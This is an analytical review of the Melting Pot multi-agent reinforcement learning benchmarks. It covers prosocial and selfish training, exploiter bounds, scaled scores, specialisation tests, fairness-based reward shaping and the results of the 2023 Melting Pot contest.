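The experiment covered 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues used three learning algorithms: A3C, an established general-purpose method; V-MPO, a newer one that had done very well in single-agent tests; and OPRE, which its designers had made for games with several agents. Each came in a selfish version, in which agents learned from their own rewards, and a prosocial version, in which every agent learned from the average reward of all the players. (In a zero-sum game that average is always zero, so prosocial training makes no sense there.)

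For each substrate, the researchers trained one agent per player, each for a billion steps. They ran each combination of algorithm and substrate only once, so the result of any single comparison may be partly due to chance.

Melting Pot also measures two reference agents. One acts at random. The other, called an exploiter, is a selfish A3C agent that trains for up to a billion steps in the test scenario itself, which the protocol forbids for all other agents. The exploiter is meant to approximate the best response, so its return minus a tested agent's return estimates that agent's regret.

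### Prosocial agents away from home

In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, eight players collect resources that stand for hunting stag or hunting hare. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round of a matrix game. Two stag hunters get 4 each. A hare hunter always gets 2, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0. Mixed collections count in proportion, so a player with three stag resources and one hare resource who meets a pure stag hunter gets 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. The player with the smaller reward then sits out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. After a tie, the player hit by the beam sits out.

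Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix works the same way, but players earn something only if they choose the same composer. Half of them get 3 for matching on Bach and 2 for matching on Stravinsky, and the other half get the reverse.

The table gives raw returns. In each of these scenarios, one focal agent visits seven bots that all make the same choice.

| Agent | Stag Hunt: own population | Stag hunters | Hare hunters | Bach or Stravinsky: own population | Bach fans | Stravinsky fans |
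|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 29.8 | 34.2 | 28.6 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| A3C, prosocial | 26.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| OPRE, selfish | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Exploiter | – | 65.9 | 54.4 | – | 14.9 | 6.5 |

Prosocial OPRE has the highest training return of the four agents in Stag Hunt, and all four have about the same training return in Bach or Stravinsky. With unfamiliar players, the prosocial agents do worse in every column. Prosocial OPRE earns only 2.4 with hare hunters, compared with 1.3 for a random agent.

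Leibo and colleagues conclude that defectors could exploit the prosocial agents because those agents had learned only to cooperate, which was all they needed in self-play. This is consistent with what happens among hare hunters, where an agent that keeps hunting stag gets nothing from each encounter and then sits out.

But it can't be the whole explanation. The bots in the stag column cooperate, and prosocial OPRE still falls from 41.6 to 16.4 among them. The Bach and Stravinsky fans don't defect either, but they have fixed preferences. Even selfish A3C drops from 10.8 to 1.7 among the Stravinsky fans, which looks like an ordinary clash of conventions.

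The prisoner's dilemma version of the game shows the problem more clearly. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. Prosocial A3C earns 20.0 in its own population but 5.7 among seven bots that nearly always cooperate. Selfish A3C earns 30.9 among the same bots. Defecting against a cooperator earns only a third more per encounter than cooperating, so most of the fivefold difference between the two agents must come from the number of encounters.

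The sitting-out rule may explain why prosocial agents do badly even among cooperators, though Leibo and colleagues didn't test this. When a whole group shares its rewards, it makes little difference which of two cooperators has to sit out, so a prosocial agent has little reason to learn to strike first. In the test only its own return counts, and the bots may well strike before it does. If this explanation is right, part of the prosocial agents' drop comes from the change in objective rather than from the strangers' behaviour.

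Commons Harvest: Open supports the original explanation better. Sixteen players gather apples, which regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so a patch that players strip bare is lost for good. The selfish agents strip everything and earn about 16 each, less than the 30.0 that random agents earn. Prosocial V-MPO agents learn restraint and earn 65.7. When two of the sixteen players are greedy, aggressive bots, the prosocial agents' return falls to 24.5, and with six such bots it falls to 13.4. The selfish agents still earn about 16 in both cases, so their gap is close to zero, because they strip the patches even without the bots.

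Selfish training can also produce a population that depends on everybody's good behaviour. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms full of resources. They earn a steady income from whatever they claim, but they can also break down walls, destroy resources and knock one another out of the game. Selfish A3C agents earned 236.3 when they played among themselves, but a single agent placed with eight aggressive bots earned 27.3. The exploiter earned 273.4 in the same position, so the agent's regret was at least 246 points, and nearly all of its loss was avoidable.

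### Clean Up, where selfish agents learn nothing

In the game Clean Up, seven players eat apples that grow only if a river stays clean. Cleaning the river means leaving the orchard, so the cleaner gives up apples while everyone else benefits. A selfish learner has little reason to clean. Under prosocial training, the cleaner gets a seventh of the reward for every apple that anyone eats.

| Agent | Own population | With four altruists | With three free riders | With one reciprocator |
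|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 35.7 |
| A3C, prosocial | 36.9 | 380.3 | 3.5 | 144.9 |
| OPRE, selfish | 0.0 | 330.6 | 0.0 | 76.8 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 72.8 | 290.7 | 18.7 | 124.9 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 0.0 | 280.5 | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 188.6 | 354.5 | 28.4 | 250.5 |
| Exploiter | – | 722.6 | 0.0 | 160.3 |

The altruists are bots that clean and rarely eat, the free riders only eat, and the reciprocator cleans as long as somebody else does.

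Leibo and colleagues report that only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. This is clearly true when agents play within their own populations, where random agents earn 0.1 and all three selfish groups earn nothing, but less true in the scenarios. Selfish OPRE agents do better than prosocial ones among the altruists, because they can eat while someone else cleans. With two bots that clean only if at least two others are cleaning, random agents earn 42.0 and selfish OPRE agents earn 134.4.

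Selfish OPRE has a gap of −330.6 among the altruists, although it has learned nothing about cleaning the river. Prosocial V-MPO has a gap of +160.2 with the free riders, yet earns more there than any other agent in the table. Ranking agents by their gaps would put these two in the wrong order for almost any purpose.

Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones on average across the suite. Leibo and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning from a shared reward. In a group of eight, most of an agent's reward is unrelated to what it has just done, and an agent can learn to be lazy because the others earn its reward. Clean Up was an exception, which the researchers take to mean that agents will need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to circumstances. That seems right, though neither kind of training gives agents much practice in telling those circumstances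 apart.

### Exploiters that do worse than the agents they should bound

An exploiter's return shows that at least one policy can earn that much in a scenario, so it is good evidence that a poor score was avoidable, but much weaker evidence that no policy could do better. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiters earned 0.0 and prosocial V-MPO earned 28.4. Selfish agents trained to fill the four focal seats face the same dilemma as before. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within the focal group would give a better bound.

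Exploiters fail in competitive games for a different reason. In King of the Hill, two teams fight over an area in the middle of the map. Against one group of bots, the exploiters scored −991.1, about the same as random agents, while V-MPO agents trained by self-play scored 627.8. The bots were too strong for a beginner to learn anything from. In self-play, the opponents also start as beginners and improve at about the same pace.

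Random agents are also a poor lower bound in some games. In one cooking substrate, where players on either side of a counter must cooperate, no group of agents learned to deliver anything, so every group earned 0.0 in self-play. In the visitor scenario, three competent bots do the cooking, and a random agent alongside them earned 198.6. V-MPO earned only 125.0, presumably because it got in the way. By the raw gap, V-MPO still did 125 points better with these unfamiliar bots than in self-play.

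### Scaled scores

Returns vary enormously between substrates, from about 10 in Bach or Stravinsky to several hundred in Clean Up. To compare them, Leibo and colleagues rescale the returns in each scenario:

scaled score = (*R* − lowest *R*) / (highest *R* − lowest *R*)

The worst agent in that scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. Often these are the random agent and the exploiter.

Subtracting an agent's scaled test score from its scaled self-play score can show a loss even when its return rose, because the two scores are scaled to different ranges. In Stag Hunt, selfish A3C earned 29.8 in self-play, where returns ran from 1.2 to 41.6, so its scaled score was 0.71. Among the stag hunters it earned 34.2, but returns there ran from 2.7 to 65.9, so its scaled score was 0.50. The subtraction gives a loss of 0.21, although the agent earned more with strangers. Trained agents look better in self-play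 than in most scenarios because the self-play range has no exploiter to raise its top end.

Scaled scores still work for comparing two agents in the same scenario. But an average over scenarios depends on which agents were compared, because adding one very good or very bad agent changes the other agents' scores.

### Who else gains or loses

The main score doesn't measure what happens to the background players. In the prisoner's dilemma scenario with seven cooperators, the scenario description states that the visitor's objective is to exploit them, and the exploiter earned 55.7. A visitor that cooperated with them would score lower, although many people would prefer such a visitor.

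This is why Leibo and colleagues also measure the background players' average return. They add a measure of how equally those players share it:

*Q* = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / (2*m* · Σᵢ *r*ᵢ)

Here *m* is the number of background players and *r*ᵢ is the return of player *i*, with negative returns counted as zero. The double sum adds up the differences in return between all pairs of players. *Q* is 1 if everyone earns the same and falls to 1/*m* if one player gets everything.

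On average, background players earned more with prosocial visitors than with selfish ones. The exceptions were the cooking games and two games about chemical reactions, where prosocial agents had mostly failed to learn the task and so didn't help the background players. Prosocial visitors usually didn't make the background players' returns less equal. In Chicken, where two aggressive players do worst of all, they greatly raised the background players' average return but made returns slightly less equal, probably because there weren't enough prosocial partners for every background player to exploit.

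The prosocial agents scored low among strangers, but the score counts only their own rewards. That is the right measure for a company that wants its agents to win. Melting Pot's headline ranking leaves out the background return, which matters at least as much to anyone worried about the people those agents will meet.

### The larger suite of 2022

Agapiou and colleagues more than doubled the number of substrates, more than tripled the number of scenarios, and added support for games in which players have different roles. They also ran each experiment three times.

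Several of the 2021 findings changed. A3C, which had come last of the three algorithms, now came first. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they had added a component that normalises the size of the learning signal, which V-MPO already had in 2021. They warn against using the results to judge any algorithm. If one component can reverse the ranking, the 2021 order is weak evidence of which approach to social learning is better.

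Prosocial agents still did worse overall, but they were now the best in Stag Hunt, where they had done badly a year earlier. Both the training and the tests had changed. All three 2021 Stag Hunt scenarios with background players were in visitor mode, so prosocial agents were always outnumbered. In some of the new suite's scenarios, five focal agents play with three bots and can hunt stag with one another. The suite also has a two-player version with partners that play tit-for-tat, where hunting stag is the right policy. Whether prosocial training looks robust in Stag Hunt may therefore depend largely on how many of the other players are strangers and how those strangers behave.

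Agapiou and colleagues saved each population at regular intervals during training and tested the saved versions in every scenario. This is a good way to look for the social robustness gap because it can reveal populations whose training return keeps rising while their return with strangers falls. They publish separate curves for each substrate but give no overall count of how often the two returns diverge. They report that test scores were above random in most games but left a lot of room for improvement. In the cooking games, rock-paper-scissors and Capture the Flag, the agents scored close to random.

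The larger suite also has more faulty bounds. In 16 scenarios, the exploiters did no better than random agents. In five of these, all in a rock-paper-scissors game, the researchers replaced the exploiters with OPRE-trained ones that did well. In the other 11, scaled scores look higher than they should.

Coins, a two-player social dilemma, has the opposite fault. Mutual defection usually earns about zero and mutual cooperation earns a lot, but random play earns a large negative return. If random agents got −100 and every trained agent got between −2 and 0, all the trained agents would have scaled scores of at least 0.98. Agapiou and colleagues watched their trained agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate, despite their high scores.

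### Training methods tested with Melting Pot

*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), short for ranked policy memory, was an early attempt to improve these scores. The method saves the agents' policies throughout training and groups them into ranks by the return they earned. At the start of some episodes, it fills each seat by drawing a rank at random and then a saved policy from that rank. Weak policies therefore appear as often as strong ones, even if most of the saved policies are strong. The agents then learn from the resulting games.

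This is similar to how Strouse and colleagues used half-trained snapshots in Overcooked, but here all the policies come from a single training run. They vary in skill but may still share habits learned in that run, as the earlier versions of the giver did in the robot handover.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on six substrates and report gains of "up to 402% on average". Percentages are an awkward measure of improvement here because they can be huge when the starting return is close to zero. With the free riders in Clean Up, prosocial A3C earned 3.5 and prosocial V-MPO earned 28.4, which is 711% more, but both returns are small compared with the 188.6 that V-MPO earned among the players it trained with.

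In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a single agent to adjust to both teammates and opponents. The agent keeps a memory of how others have behaved. During play it retrieves examples of teammates' behaviour that led to high rewards and opponents' behaviour that led to low ones. A second network uses these examples to set the parameters of the agent's policy, so the policy can change depending on who else is playing. Another component translates what the other players see into the agent's point of view.

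Wang and colleagues report better results than existing methods, but unlike Melting Pot, they change the environment and the task along with the other players. Melting Pot allows unlimited practice on the test substrate so that only the players are new. Wang and colleagues' test is harder and perhaps closer to real use, but if an agent does badly, one can't tell whether the unfamiliar players or the unfamiliar game caused the poor result. A good score may also come from being better at learning new games.

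Other recent work uses Melting Pot's games for different purposes. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) concerns agents that see only their immediate surroundings and must infer what an unseen partner is doing. The method learns a compact description of the partner and a running estimate of the partner's hidden situation. It had the highest mean performance across three environments, but only one was a Melting Pot substrate, so the result covers very little of the suite.

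*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains a single policy to play many video game characters, each from a description. It uses Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Open and a two-player prisoner's dilemma from Melting Pot, with ten characters for training and two held out. The main measures are whether a character can be identified from its movements and how much the characters' policies differ. A set of distinctive characters could score well on both while earning no reward with unfamiliar players.

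## Changed roles: specialists and asymmetric players in Melting Pot

A Melting Pot scenario adds unfamiliar players and also reshuffles the trained agents, and the reshuffling alone can make a successful team fail. Suppose a job needs one worker to hold a ladder and another to climb it. The pair earns 1 if both tasks get done and 0 otherwise. During training, agent A has learned always to hold and agent B always to climb, so together they earn 1.

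Now draw two players at random from this population, allowing the same agent to come up twice. Half the draws give one holder and one climber, and the other half give two of the same, so the average return is 0.5. Two copies of A earn 0, and so do two copies of B. A policy that looks for the free task and takes it, much as a good Overcooked partner does, earns 1 in every case. (Two copies of it still need some way to avoid grabbing the same task at the same moment, such as starting at different distances from the ladder.)

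The problem gets worse as the number of jobs grows. If *n* agents have each learned a different one of *n* essential jobs, then *n* players drawn at random with replacement cover every job with probability *n*!/*n*ⁿ, which is 50% for two jobs, 22% for three and 0.24% for eight. The odds are much better when more agents have learned a job than are needed to do it. If two of the seven agents in Clean Up have learned to clean, and one cleaner is enough to keep some apples growing, seven random draws will include a cleaner about nine times in ten.

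Agapiou and colleagues drew their agents without replacement in training, so each agent filled at most one seat and every specialist was always present. In testing they drew with replacement, so one agent could fill several seats while another sat out. The 2021 experiments deliberately had the same mismatch. Leibo and colleagues want agents to divide the labour during the test by responding to what the others are doing, and want populations to have enough redundancy to cope with an unlucky draw.

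This makes the social robustness gap harder to interpret, because a lower return in a scenario may come from the strangers, the reshuffling or both. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the trained population fills four seats. If only two of its seven agents clean, 26% of draws contain no cleaner, and nobody gets apples, however the free riders behave. Filling every seat with trained agents drawn with replacement would isolate the effect of reshuffling. Leibo and colleagues define this measure, but the self-play score they report is the training return, which the agents earned with all the specialists present.

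### When everyone runs the same policy

The universalization test, the extreme case of reshuffling, fills every seat with the same randomly drawn policy to answer the question "what if everyone behaved like that?" The test needs no bots, so developers could easily include it in training, but it would then no longer measure generalisation. Leibo and colleagues use it mainly to diagnose failures. In Territory it identifies agents that are too aggressive, and in Clean Up it identifies agents that never clean and agents that do little but clean.

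In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, Melting Pot exposes specialists. Players carry molecules around a map, one at a time, and reactions occur when the right molecules come close together. Two cycles of reactions produce food, which rewards the player carrying it when it reacts. Both cycles use energy that gradually dissipates, and players can make more energy only by bringing together a by-product of each cycle, so the group has to keep both running.

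Each bot in this game specialises in one cycle. The table compares the selfish agents' returns with those of the exploiter, which trained in the test scenario.

| Company | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own population | 82.3 | 237.9 | 185.6 | – |
| Half the players are bots running cycle A | 62.5 | 165.7 | 118.0 | 206.1 |
| Half the players are bots running cycle B | 31.1 | 139.1 | 96.0 | 162.3 |
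| One specialist bot joins | 55.9 | 177.6 | 122.7 | 153.8 |
| Visit to a population of specialist bots | 69.8 | 138.6 | 148.2 | 156.4 |
| Copies of one policy | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.9 | – |

OPRE keeps between 58% and 75% of its training return in the scenarios with bots, but less than 1% when every player runs the same policy. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some of its agents had learned specialised policies that rely on others to behave in a particular way. Nearly all of them seem to have done so, because if even one agent in ten had been a generalist whose copies together earned the usual 237.9, the average score would have been about 24.

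These agents probably coped with the bots because a few random draws usually include both kinds of specialist. Suppose half the trained agents run each cycle and four of them join a group of bots that run cycle A. All four will be cycle A specialists only one time in sixteen. With copies of a single policy, one cycle is missing every time. (A near-zero score could also mean that capable generalists all rushed for the same molecules and got in one another's way, which the return alone can't rule out.)

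The result depends heavily on what players have to do. Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction uses the same mechanics but requires players to alternate between two reactions. In this game, V-MPO agents earned 177.6 in their own population and 138.0 when all players were copies of one policy, which was more than they earned in any scenario with bots. Leibo and colleagues suggest that universalization is easier here because choosing the right partners matters so much.

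Prosocial V-MPO shows the same contrast in two social dilemmas. In Commons Harvest: Open, its return hardly changed under universalization, where all players are copies of one policy. It went from 65.7 to 65.9, because keeping the apple patches alive requires the same restraint from everybody. In Clean Up, where some players have to clean while others eat, its return fell from 188.6 to 13.5. The other two prosocial groups, OPRE and A3C, had lower training returns in Clean Up but earned more than V-MPO under universalization, at 16.7 and 20.9. Universalization thus reversed the order of the three groups, which would make sense if the group with the highest training return had also divided its labour most sharply.

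### Why one might want specialists anyway

Specialisation is often efficient, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. OPRE's specialists earned more in training than any other agents in Metabolic Cycles. If an operator always deploys the same team together, two copies of the ladder-holder will never meet, and a test that pairs them measures a risk the operator doesn't face. Universalization is a poor test of such a team because a role can be useful even if the group would fail when everyone took it.

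Flexible policies can also earn less than specialists. Suppose the policy that looks for the free task earns 0.9 because looking takes a little time. The specialists earn 1 when the trained pair stays together and 0.5 on average when players are drawn at random. If a random draw replaces the trained pair in a fraction *q* of episodes, the specialists average 1 − 0.5*q*, so they earn more than the flexible policy when *q* is below 0.2.

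The objection therefore holds for teams that stay together, but many won't. In the self-driving car example, the mix of cars on the road may change from one day to the next, for instance when a competitor recalls its vehicles. Even a fixed pair can lose a member. If the holder breaks down and the only spare is another climber, the pair earns nothing.

Labeling the specialists is an easier fix than making every agent a generalist. An operator who knows that A holds and B climbs can always send one of each. The original Melting Pot protocol did not allow this because it drew every player from one undifferentiated population.

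### Roles that the game assigns

Melting Pot 2.0 allows role labels when the differences between players are part of the game. A training method submits policies conditioned on role, and the test fills each seat with a policy meant for that seat's role. In Fruit Market, for example, apple farmers harvest apples more easily but get more reward from bananas, and banana farmers are the reverse. A policy trained as an apple farmer would never play a banana farmer in the test. But the test still draws policies with replacement within each role, so it still penalises an undeclared division of labour among the apple farmers.

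The mix of roles and the number of players in a test are also unknown during training. Some Fruit Market scenarios have sixteen players and others have twelve. Researchers may train with any mix the game supports, but in their experiments Agapiou and colleagues always used each game's default mix, and each agent kept the same role throughout. Their agents therefore had no practice with the other mixes they met in testing.

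Allelopathic Harvest illustrates the effect of changing the mix of players. Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, initially split equally among red, green and blue. By default, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. A player gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour, but that takes time they could spend eating.

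An unripe berry ripens at each step with probability

*p* = 5 × 10⁻⁶ · *b*

where *b* is the number of plants of its colour. The whole field therefore produces berries fastest when every plant is the same colour. The table shows what this implies for a 2,000-step episode if the field has the given colours from the start. It assumes that players eat every berry as soon as it ripens, that each group eats its favourite colour, and that they share the rest equally.

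| Field | Berries produced | Return of a red-preferring player | Return of a green-preferring player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of each colour | 404 | 42 | 42 |
| Half red, half green | 606 | 76 | 76 |
| All green | 1,211 | 76 | 151 |
| All red | 1,211 | 151 | 76 |

A player who prefers red berries does as well in an all-green field as in one split evenly between red and green, because the all-green field's faster growth makes up for its less rewarding berries. Each group still prefers a field of its own colour, and every player would rather let others do the planting.

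In training, eight players prefer red and eight prefer green, so the red-preferring agents have a reasonable chance of turning the field red. One test scenario puts four of them among twelve bots that plant green. The four are too few to win, and Agapiou and colleagues say they must accept the green convention. In a second scenario, the twelve bots plant red, so the four agents can join in. In a third, the trained population fills fourteen of the sixteen seats, mostly with red-preferring players, and needs to stop two bots from planting against its convention. Players can do this by firing a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes away 10 points and temporarily removes the target. The same red-preferring role therefore requires giving in, joining in or enforcing a rule, depending on the other players.

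Leibo and colleagues tested an earlier version of the scenario with the green-planting bots in 2021. Selfish A3C agents earned 63.8 in their own population and 137.5 as visitors, while selfish OPRE agents went from 61.4 to 140.3. If the A3C visitors ate only green berries, the four of them took 550, or nearly half of what an all-green field could produce. They may have succeeded by eating while the bots planted, without recognising any convention. Prosocial A3C agents fell from 60.4 to 14.0. The exploiter earned 161.2, so the prosocial agents could have earned at least 147 points more.

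A player's job can depend on how its partner behaves, even when the mix of roles stays the same. Daycare has one parent and one child. The child can eat only one kind of fruit and can't reach fruit on trees, while the parent can reach all the fruit but can't see which kind the child likes. The child should stand at the fruit it wants until a helpful parent picks it, but if the parent ignores it, the child does better to leave the trees and search for fruit on shrubs. A child that has trained only with helpful parents may keep waiting at a tree even when its new parent ignores it.

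### Incentives built for equal players

Unequal roles can also spoil the incentives that researchers use to encourage cooperation. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, study two methods that add a fairness term to each agent's reward during training. Both keep a running score *e* of how well each agent has done recently. The method called inequity aversion replaces agent *i*'s reward *r*ᵢ with

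*r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0)

where *N* is the number of agents and the sums run over the others. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. The other method, social value orientation, computes an angle from the ratio of the others' average score to the agent's own. It penalises the agent for straying from a target angle, and at 45° the target is equality.

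Among identical players, unequal scores usually mean that someone has defected. Demir and colleagues show why this inference fails when players differ, using a prisoner's dilemma where each year in prison counts as −1. One player has a prior conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, the first offender gets −1 and the repeat offender −6. If only the repeat offender defects, the first offender gets −3 and the repeat offender −5, so the gap between their scores is smaller than when both cooperate.

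The inequality is 5 when both cooperate but only 2 when the repeat offender defects, so a penalty for inequality encourages this player to defect. The table shows this calculation for one round in which the first offender cooperates and α and β are both 0.5.

| Rewards of the repeat offender | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | −6 | −5 |
| Inequity aversion, raw scores | −8.5 | −6 |
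| Inequity aversion, rescaled scores | −6 | −5.5 |
| Inequity aversion, same game without the extra years | −1 | −1.5 |

Without the extra five years, inequity aversion makes cooperation the better choice. With them, it raises the gain from defecting from 1 to 2.5.

The rescaled row uses Demir and colleagues' correction, which puts each agent's score on a scale from 0 (that agent's lowest outcome) to 1 (its highest) before comparing two agents. When both players cooperate, each scores 0.67 and the penalty is zero. When the repeat offender defects alone, the players score 1 and 0, so the penalty now discourages defection. With these weights, the penalty only halves the temptation to defect, and β would have to exceed 1 to remove it.

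In longer games, the method uses the lowest and highest running scores an agent has had so far in the episode. This is practical but imperfect, since an agent that others have exploited from the start may never have scored high enough to show how well it could do. Demir and colleagues also add a weight for each agent that multiplies the fairness term, so that agents whose actions affect others more can face stronger social incentives. In their version, each agent learns about others' scores only from the agents it can see, which pass on what they last heard about the rest.

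Demir and colleagues tested the full method in Coins and Harvest, two games that also have versions in Melting Pot. In Coins, each of two agents gets 1 for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour. They made the players unequal by giving one agent 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, and scaled the penalties to match. Agents without a fairness term took every coin and had average returns of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, while the corrected version led both agents to sooner take only coins of their own colour.

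In Harvest, where apples regrow as they do in Commons Harvest: Open, five of the ten agents got three times as much reward per apple as the others. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the penalty for being behind was so heavy that the low-reward agents stopped moving. Under social value orientation, both groups fired their beams equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting them to narrow the gap in rewards. The difference in time spent out of the game disappeared with the corrected method. The correction also helped when the agents had unequal abilities, for instance when half the Harvest players had a wider beam.

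These learning curves are for agents playing with the group they trained in, so they don't measure how the agents would do with strangers. They show that a fairness term can teach agents to defect or do nothing even within that group. The correction also relies on designers to choose the agents' weights in advance, according to how much influence each type has. That is easier in a fixed group than in a test like Allelopathic Harvest, where half or a quarter of the players may prefer red.

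## The 2023 Melting Pot contest and what its scores measured

Allelopathic Harvest was also one of four substrates in a public contest held from August to November 2023. In most of the studies so far, the people who invented a training method also tested it. The contest instead invited outsiders to score as high as they could by any means, which is a good way to find out what behavior earns a high score.

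*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The other three substrates were Clean Up, Territory: Rooms and the eight-player version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players collect resources before they meet. The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which they define informally as an agent's ability to achieve its goals with a wide range of other agents, in ways that also promote social welfare. But they ranked the teams by focal return alone. They explained on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page that agents must cooperate to earn a high return in these games.

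Trivedi and colleagues state a weaker condition in the contest report, which is that they restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The scenarios didn't require agents to promote social welfare, and several of the leading teams found other ways to achieve their goals.

### Three rounds and a score

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
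|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out ones | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, teams could study the code of the bots they would meet. In the ten-day practice phase, they saw only their scores but could still change their agents. For the final, each team picked up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted. Teams had therefore already received feedback on 12 of the 51 scenarios before the final, so those 12 were not strictly held-out. Trivedi and colleagues also concede that the final scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than they had expected.

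The contest used Melting Pot's scaled scores, but with a range fixed in advance. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, a score of 0 in each scenario matched the worst of the baseline results that Agapiou and colleagues had published for their own agents, and a score of 1 matched the best. The organisers averaged the scores within each substrate and then across the four substrates.

Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, with no upper limit. An average above 1 doesn't mean that a team beat the best baseline in every scenario, because a 3 in one scenario and a 0 in another average 1.5. The highest scores are possible in scenarios where every baseline did badly. In the 2021 tests with free riders in Clean Up, returns ranged from 0.0 to 28.4. On that scale, a population that earned 100 would score 3.5.

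Eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1.0. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed 26 entries from twelve of the teams. The entries' normalized scores averaged about 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The confidence intervals of the leading teams barely overlapped. Trivedi and colleagues also recalculated the ranking without the top and bottom quarter of episodes. The order stayed the same, but the gaps between teams were much smaller, so unusually good or bad episodes accounted for part of the leaders' margins.

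### A winner written by hand

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training policies. It watched how the rules performed and corrected them. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because the games are fairly easy for a person to understand, and they think trained policies might have done better than written rules in more complicated games.

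The rules for Clean Up avoid the problem of a missing specialist by giving each agent its job based on where it stands, so any random draw of copies will include a cleaner. The agents first line up at the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners, and the others at the wall pick apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner goes to eat when it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or when enough other players have been in the water (two for the first cleaner, three for the second). It returns once it has seen no apples for three steps.

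The rules for the other games take less account of what anyone else wants. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent goes to the nearest ripe berry. If there is none, it replants the nearest bush as red, and it fires at any green player within range. In the prisoner's dilemma, it collects the resource that stands for defection and takes the cooperative one only when it can see no other. Once it has two of either, it looks for the nearest player to interact with. These rules don't depend on whether that player has cooperated or defected before.

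In Territory: Rooms, the agents start with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. A neighbour who doesn't perform the routine must be a bot. Later, when two players first meet, each is supposed to fire the claiming beam as a greeting. A player seen firing it more than eight times must also be a bot, because there are only eight others to greet. From step 70, or sooner if a bot comes in, the agents leave their rooms. They break through walls to take territory and hunt any bots they can reach, attacking just after a bot has fired, when it can't yet fire again.

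### Friends and strangers

The contest's scoring rule made secret greetings useful. Only the focal agents' returns counted, so the ideal entry would treat its own copies well and take what it could from the bots. It would have to tell them apart without a channel for messages. Of the five teams whose methods Trivedi and colleagues describe in detail, three used the agents' movements or colours as signals. A fourth, MeltingTeam, believed that the best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own copies and defect against the bots. It couldn't find a way to tell them apart from the images, so it trained agents that simply cooperated.

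One of the three, the team rookie, had its agents turn blue in Allelopathic Harvest because blue was unpopular and would identify them to one another. The team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, noticed on the last day, and did poorly in that game.

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal and background returns of the top twelve submissions. When focal returns were high, the background bots' returns were often low, especially with hand-coded entries. In one video from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents work together to knock the only bot out of the game and then share the land. In a Clean Up scenario, the bots start cleaning the river if one focal agent starts. The focal agents line up to recognise one another, get the bots to clean, and from then on only eat apples.

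The organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't allowed for hand-written ones. Leibo and colleagues had proposed the background return as a secondary measure in 2021, but it played no part in the ranking. With hindsight, Trivedi and colleagues recommend using several measures of social welfare. They would also rank teams within each substrate, because the top two teams had done very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. (They planned to apply these lessons to a contest for language-model agents, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page places at NeurIPS 2024.)

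### One ability per demand

A single average can't show which of these things a team was good at. The organisers had tagged each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 cooperative demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness, following a convention or being a visitor. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these tags to estimate a profile for each entry with a measurement layout, a statistical model that infers hidden abilities from scores and from what each test required.

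The model gives an entry an ability θ between 0 and 1 for each demand, and one base chance ρ, which applies wherever a demand is absent. It multiplies the seven factors:

expected score = λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ₇

where λⱼ = θⱼ if the scenario makes demand *j*, and λⱼ = ρ if it doesn't. Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the factors multiply, strength at one demand can't make up for weakness at another.

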